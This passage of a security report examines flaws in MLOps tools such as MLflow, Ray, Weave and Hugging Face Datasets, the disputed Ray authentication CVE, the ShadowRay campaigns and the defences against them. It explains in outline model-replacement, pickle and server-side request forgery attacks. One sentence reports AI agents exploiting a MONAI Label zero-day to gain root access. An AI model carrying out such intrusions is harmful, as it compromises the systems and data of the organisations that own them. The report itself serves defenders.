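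Hawkins shows that the permission to change a model may be granted somewhere a company doesn't expect. In SageMaker, the attacker needed only read access to the machine learning service, but read and write access to the general file storage that held the models. A company that restricts its registry but leaves this storage open has not protected its models. X-Force Red used the method to replace a pickle model with one that would give the attacker control of the machine that ran it.

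**Other machines load the altered models.** Fetching and loading the latest version of a model from MLflow takes about four lines of code. Users have little reason to suspect a model that comes from their company's own server. Each machine that loads an altered model without isolation runs the attacker's code.

JFrog wrote that the worm could then keep spreading through the organisation. It would quickly reach the machines that load models from this registry, but to spread further it would need new access, such as credentials for a second registry stored on one of those machines. The worm might stop at a production server that holds no credentials and runs models in a well-isolated container. An automated build job that can publish models to several other teams would give the attacker many more ways to spread it.

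## What maintainers fixed, what they disputed and what happened later

At least five of the nine projects in JFrog's *Bug Bonanza* posts fixed the flaws JFrog reported. Hugging Face also removed the default that let datasets run code, although that risk never had a CVE.

| Product | CVE | Response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | CVE-2024-27132, CVE-2024-27133 | Patched | Later than 2.9.2 |
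| Weave | CVE-2024-7340 | Patched | 0.50.8 |
| Deep Lake | CVE-2024-6507 | Patched | 3.9.11 |
| ZenML Cloud | None | Repaired the hosted service | Not applicable |
| PyTorch | None given | Refused TorchScript files when `weights_only` is on | 2.6 |
| Hugging Face Datasets | None | Made code in datasets opt-in | 2.20.0 |
| Vanna.AI | CVE-2024-5565 | Advised developers to use a sandbox | None listed |
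| H2O | CVE-2024-6960 | None listed | None listed |
| Mage AI | CVE-2024-45187 to CVE-2024-45190 | None listed | None listed |

OSV's *CVE-2024-27132* (2024) links to the code change that fixed the MLflow recipe flaw and lists 2.9.2 as the last affected version. JFrog wrote that ZenML repaired its cloud service "promptly". That repair protected every customer at once because ZenML runs the service itself. Users of the other tools are protected from these flaws only after they install the new version.

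JFrog's advisories on H2O and Mage AI, from July and August 2024, listed no fixed version. Both projects have had more than two years since then to release a fix, so the advisories are not evidence that the current versions are vulnerable. Vanna.AI's guidance leaves protection to the developers who build on the library, and some of them will never read it.

### Ray and the dispute over missing authentication

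Anyscale maintains Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs, including model training and serving, across a cluster of machines. For years, Ray ran submitted jobs with no way to check who had sent them. In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which was the missing authentication.

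In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that this was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". On this view, Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, so anyone who can reach the cluster can already run code on it and gains nothing from an attack. Security therefore has to be enforced outside the cluster, by operators who keep untrusted machines away from it. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect to secure their networks. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of protection.

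The argument fits the older CVE test, under which a flaw had to violate the product's security policy. Ray's documentation said that it was not for use outside a strictly controlled network, so if Ray ran a stranger's job on an open network, the operator had ignored the documented restriction, but Ray had not violated its security policy.

JFrog called this an unreasonable requirement for a network service, because very few of the people who install Ray can enforce it. Oligo Security, which sells protection for running applications, also pointed to Ray's own instructions. The guide to installing Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, encouraged users to make Ray's dashboard listen on every network interface, which can expose it to the internet. Some users may therefore have exposed their servers by following the guide.

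In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray machines, in hundreds of clusters, mostly to mine cryptocurrency on their expensive processors. The machines also held database passwords, remote login keys and Hugging Face tokens that would let an attacker replace an organisation's published models. The earliest trace of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE appeared. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, gives the same account, but it relies on Oligo's research, so it is not independent confirmation.

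The dispute made the attacks harder to notice. When a supplier contests a CVE, the CVE Program can mark it as disputed without deciding who is right. Oligo found that many scanning tools skip disputed entries, and that OSV's database did not contain this one. Security teams that relied on those tools got no warning about a flaw with a severity score of 9.8. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), last modified in December 2025, still marks the flaw as "Disputed".

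Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a second campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0*, a report for Oligo. They found more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. The figure overstates the number of possible victims, because some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in it. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the attackers had simply used Ray's features as designed, and Anyscale had described the software in much the same way when it argued that there was nothing to fix.

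Eight days after that report, Anyscale released Ray 2.52.0 with an option to require a token, a secret shared by all users and machines in the cluster. The option was off by default, and VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, listed that default as a flaw, CVE-2025-34351, with a severity score of 9.3. The disagreement had shifted from whether Ray should have authentication to whether it should be on by default.

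Another flaw in Ray showed why a trusted network is not enough. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explained on Anyscale's behalf how a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's laptop if Ray was running there. The developer only had to visit the page. Ray tried to reject requests that came from web pages, but an attacker could disguise them in Firefox and Safari. The attacker also had to trick the browser into treating the malicious site and the local copy of Ray as the same site. The attack would work even on a well-protected office network, because the developer's own browser sent the request.

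Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw in November 2025. On 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. The attacks threatened people who had not upgraded in the nine months since the fix. Saglam recommended turning on token authentication as well as upgrading, because a malicious page cannot read or guess the token.

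Anyscale has since gone further and made token authentication the default in Ray. According to the documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. However, if a user of version 2.59 starts a cluster from the command line and has no token yet, Ray shows a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. According to the same documentation, tokens never expire and Ray sends them unencrypted over ordinary web connections. Given these limits, Anyscale was reasonable to worry that users might rely too heavily on authentication, but this was a poor reason not to offer any.

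JFrog predicted users' behaviour better than Anyscale did, although Anyscale had the better argument about what "vulnerability" means. The prediction matters more than the definition to an organisation choosing an MLOps platform, because the versions of Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow that JFrog studied relied on the same assumption about the network as Ray. However, JFrog found no attacks on those three, and the powerful processors Ray runs on may make it an unusually attractive target.

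### Attacks on MLflow servers in 2026

Two days after listing the Ray flaw, CISA added one in MLflow, CVE-2026-64849. MLflow can use a webhook to send a notice to a web address when something changes, and it has a function for testing the address. According to the CVE Program's *MLflow* (2026), this function checked the address it received but not any address that one redirected to. It also looked up the address's location again after the check, when the answer might have changed. An attacker without an account could therefore make the MLflow server contact machines that only the server could reach, and read their replies.

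This is called server-side request forgery. It is especially damaging in the cloud, where providers run an internal metadata service that gives each server information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the owner's storage and other systems. SecurityWeek quoted the security firm watchTowr as saying that attackers were using the flaw to steal such credentials from MLflow servers and had started within hours of the CVE's assignment. MLflow 3.10.0 had added a protection against such attacks, but attackers could bypass it. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

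The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) also gives 19 August as the date of CISA's listing. The CVE record does not credit JFrog, and the flaw has a different cause from the two that JFrog found in MLflow. The attacks confirm JFrog's view that attackers would value these servers for the credentials those servers can access, but they are not evidence that anyone exploited the 2024 flaws.

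After MLflow, attackers also targeted MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. CISA listed a flaw in the tool in November, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reported that AI agents had used it to gain root access, or complete control of the machine. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers exploited it before a fix was available, so upgrading quickly would not have helped. An organisation that takes a week to install updates would have been too late for the MLflow flaw as well, but owners have more time if outsiders can't reach their servers.

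### How far to trust the severity scores

The 2026 attacks are a way to test the severity scores for JFrog's own findings. JFrog scored the flaws it found in MLflow at 7.5, while NIST scored the dataset flaw at 9.6. The ratings OSV lists for the recipe flaw also work out to 9.6.

JFrog's and NIST's scores differ largely because both attacks depend on Jupyter. An attacker can't control whether the victim uses it, which would justify JFrog's rating of the attack as complex. If the scorer assumes the victim uses Jupyter, the attack is easy, as NIST rated it. JFrog and NIST both gave the damage the highest possible ratings, which are also right only if the victim uses Jupyter. Both scores are too high for a team that runs MLflow in automated jobs with no browser.

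The exploited flaw of 2026 has a score of 9.3, so the dataset flaw from 2024 is more severe by NIST's figures. CISA's separate assessments are more informative. The CVE Program's *Insufficient sanitization in MLflow leads to XSS when running a recipe* (2024) includes CISA's assessment of the dataset flaw, made four days after JFrog published. CISA knew of demonstration code but no attacks, and judged that attackers could not automate the exploit. It marked the 2026 flaw as under active attack and possible to automate.

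To exploit the 2024 flaw, an attacker has to get a particular data scientist to run a malicious recipe or dataset, whereas the 2026 flaw lets an attacker write one program and use it against every MLflow server on the internet. CVSS gives little weight to whether a victim must act. An organisation with limited time should therefore fix an exposed server before a flaw on a laptop with a slightly higher score.

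### Fifteen critical flaws in MLflow and two in Jenkins

JFrog also used CVE counts to argue that machine learning tools are unusually insecure. In August 2024, it counted 38 CVEs of high or critical severity in MLflow over two years. In November, it compared only critical CVEs, counting 15 in MLflow and two in Jenkins, a long-established server for building and testing software. JFrog attributed the difference to the fact that the oldest open-source MLOps platforms were only about five years old and that AI experts are rarely security experts.

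Both explanations are plausible, but the counts can't confirm them, because a flaw gets a CVE only after someone finds it. Researchers were looking hard at machine learning tools in this period. According to Oligo Security, more than one team reported some of the five Ray flaws at the same time, and two researchers independently found the Vanna.AI flaw. JFrog wrote that its comparison with Jenkins drew on its own investigation and public research. A company that spends months searching these tools for bugs will raise the number of known bugs, whatever the quality of the code.

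The total for MLflow also depends on whose scores one uses. Under CVSS, a flaw is critical if it scores 9.0 or higher, so JFrog's dataset flaw is critical by NIST's score but only high by JFrog's own. Jenkins relies on many separate plugins, whose flaws normally get their own CVEs, so its total depends on whether one includes them.

More searching does not explain everything, however. Researchers have studied Jenkins for much longer, and its developers have had time to remove the easy mistakes. If researchers find many serious flaws in a newer tool within a few months, that suggests the easy mistakes are still there. A fair test would compare how many flaws similarly skilled researchers find in each product in the same number of hours, but JFrog did not publish such figures.

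The kinds of mistakes JFrog found are better evidence of the code's quality than the totals, which depend partly on how hard JFrog searched. Mage AI used the same API key in every installation and failed to check file paths in three different places. Weave's developers called a safe file-sending tool in a way that removed its protection. These are popular products, and web developers have known how to avoid such errors for decades.

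Older commercial software has serious flaws too, including JFrog's own. In September 2026, CISA added an entry for Artifactory, the JFrog product that stores models, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, *CISA Adds 5 Actively Exploited Artifactory, ScreenConnect, and RouterOS Flaws to KEV*, 2026). Teams that move models from a young open-source registry to an established product still need to restrict access to it and keep it up to date.

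### Which defences stop which attacks

JFrog advised organisations to disable any pipeline, registry or serving feature they do not need and to require authentication for the rest. Authentication blocks the simplest attacks, in which a stranger on the network submits a job. It does not stop someone who already has an account, as in the Weave and ZenML Cloud attacks, or who has found a saved password on a data scientist's laptop. For those cases, organisations need narrow permissions, so that an ordinary user's login can read models but not replace them.

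Isolation limits the damage an attacker's code can do once it is running. JFrog recommended running pipelines, serving and the registry in separate containers, and its comparison of KServe with Seldon Core showed that the benefit depends on what shares a container. A container does not necessarily restrict network traffic, so an MLflow server inside one may still be able to contact the cloud's metadata service. An organisation therefore also needs rules about which addresses its servers can reach.

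For Jupyter, JFrog released a free extension called XSSGuard. It sandboxes the parts of a notebook's output that could carry a malicious script, so the script can't operate the rest of JupyterLab. JFrog said this mitigates both of the MLflow flaws it disclosed. This is better than fixing one library at a time because it should also work against undiscovered cross-site scripting flaws. But somebody has to install the extension in each copy of JupyterLab, and it doesn't protect against malicious pickle files, which don't need a browser.

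Since version 2.20.0, released around June 2024, Hugging Face's Datasets library has run a dataset's script only if the user sets an option to allow it. Everyone who upgrades gets this protection by default, but a user who needs a particular dataset may still set the option without reading the script.

Scanning is the weakest of these defences. In 2024, JFrog recommended that organisations using model formats that can run code on loading scan their models, for example with PickleScan, an open-source tool that looks for dangerous instructions in pickle files. In 2025, JFrog reported three ways to get a malicious model past PickleScan. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had a reason to look for such weaknesses, but the problem applies to scanners in general. A scanner has to read a file exactly as the loading program will and recognise every function that an attacker could misuse. If it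 fails at either, it can approve a file that then runs an attacker's code.

In 2024, JFrog also recommended accepting only "safe" formats such as Safetensors, which avoids most of this guesswork. If a team needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, a scan can catch careless or familiar attacks, but the team should still load the file in a sandbox that holds no credentials.
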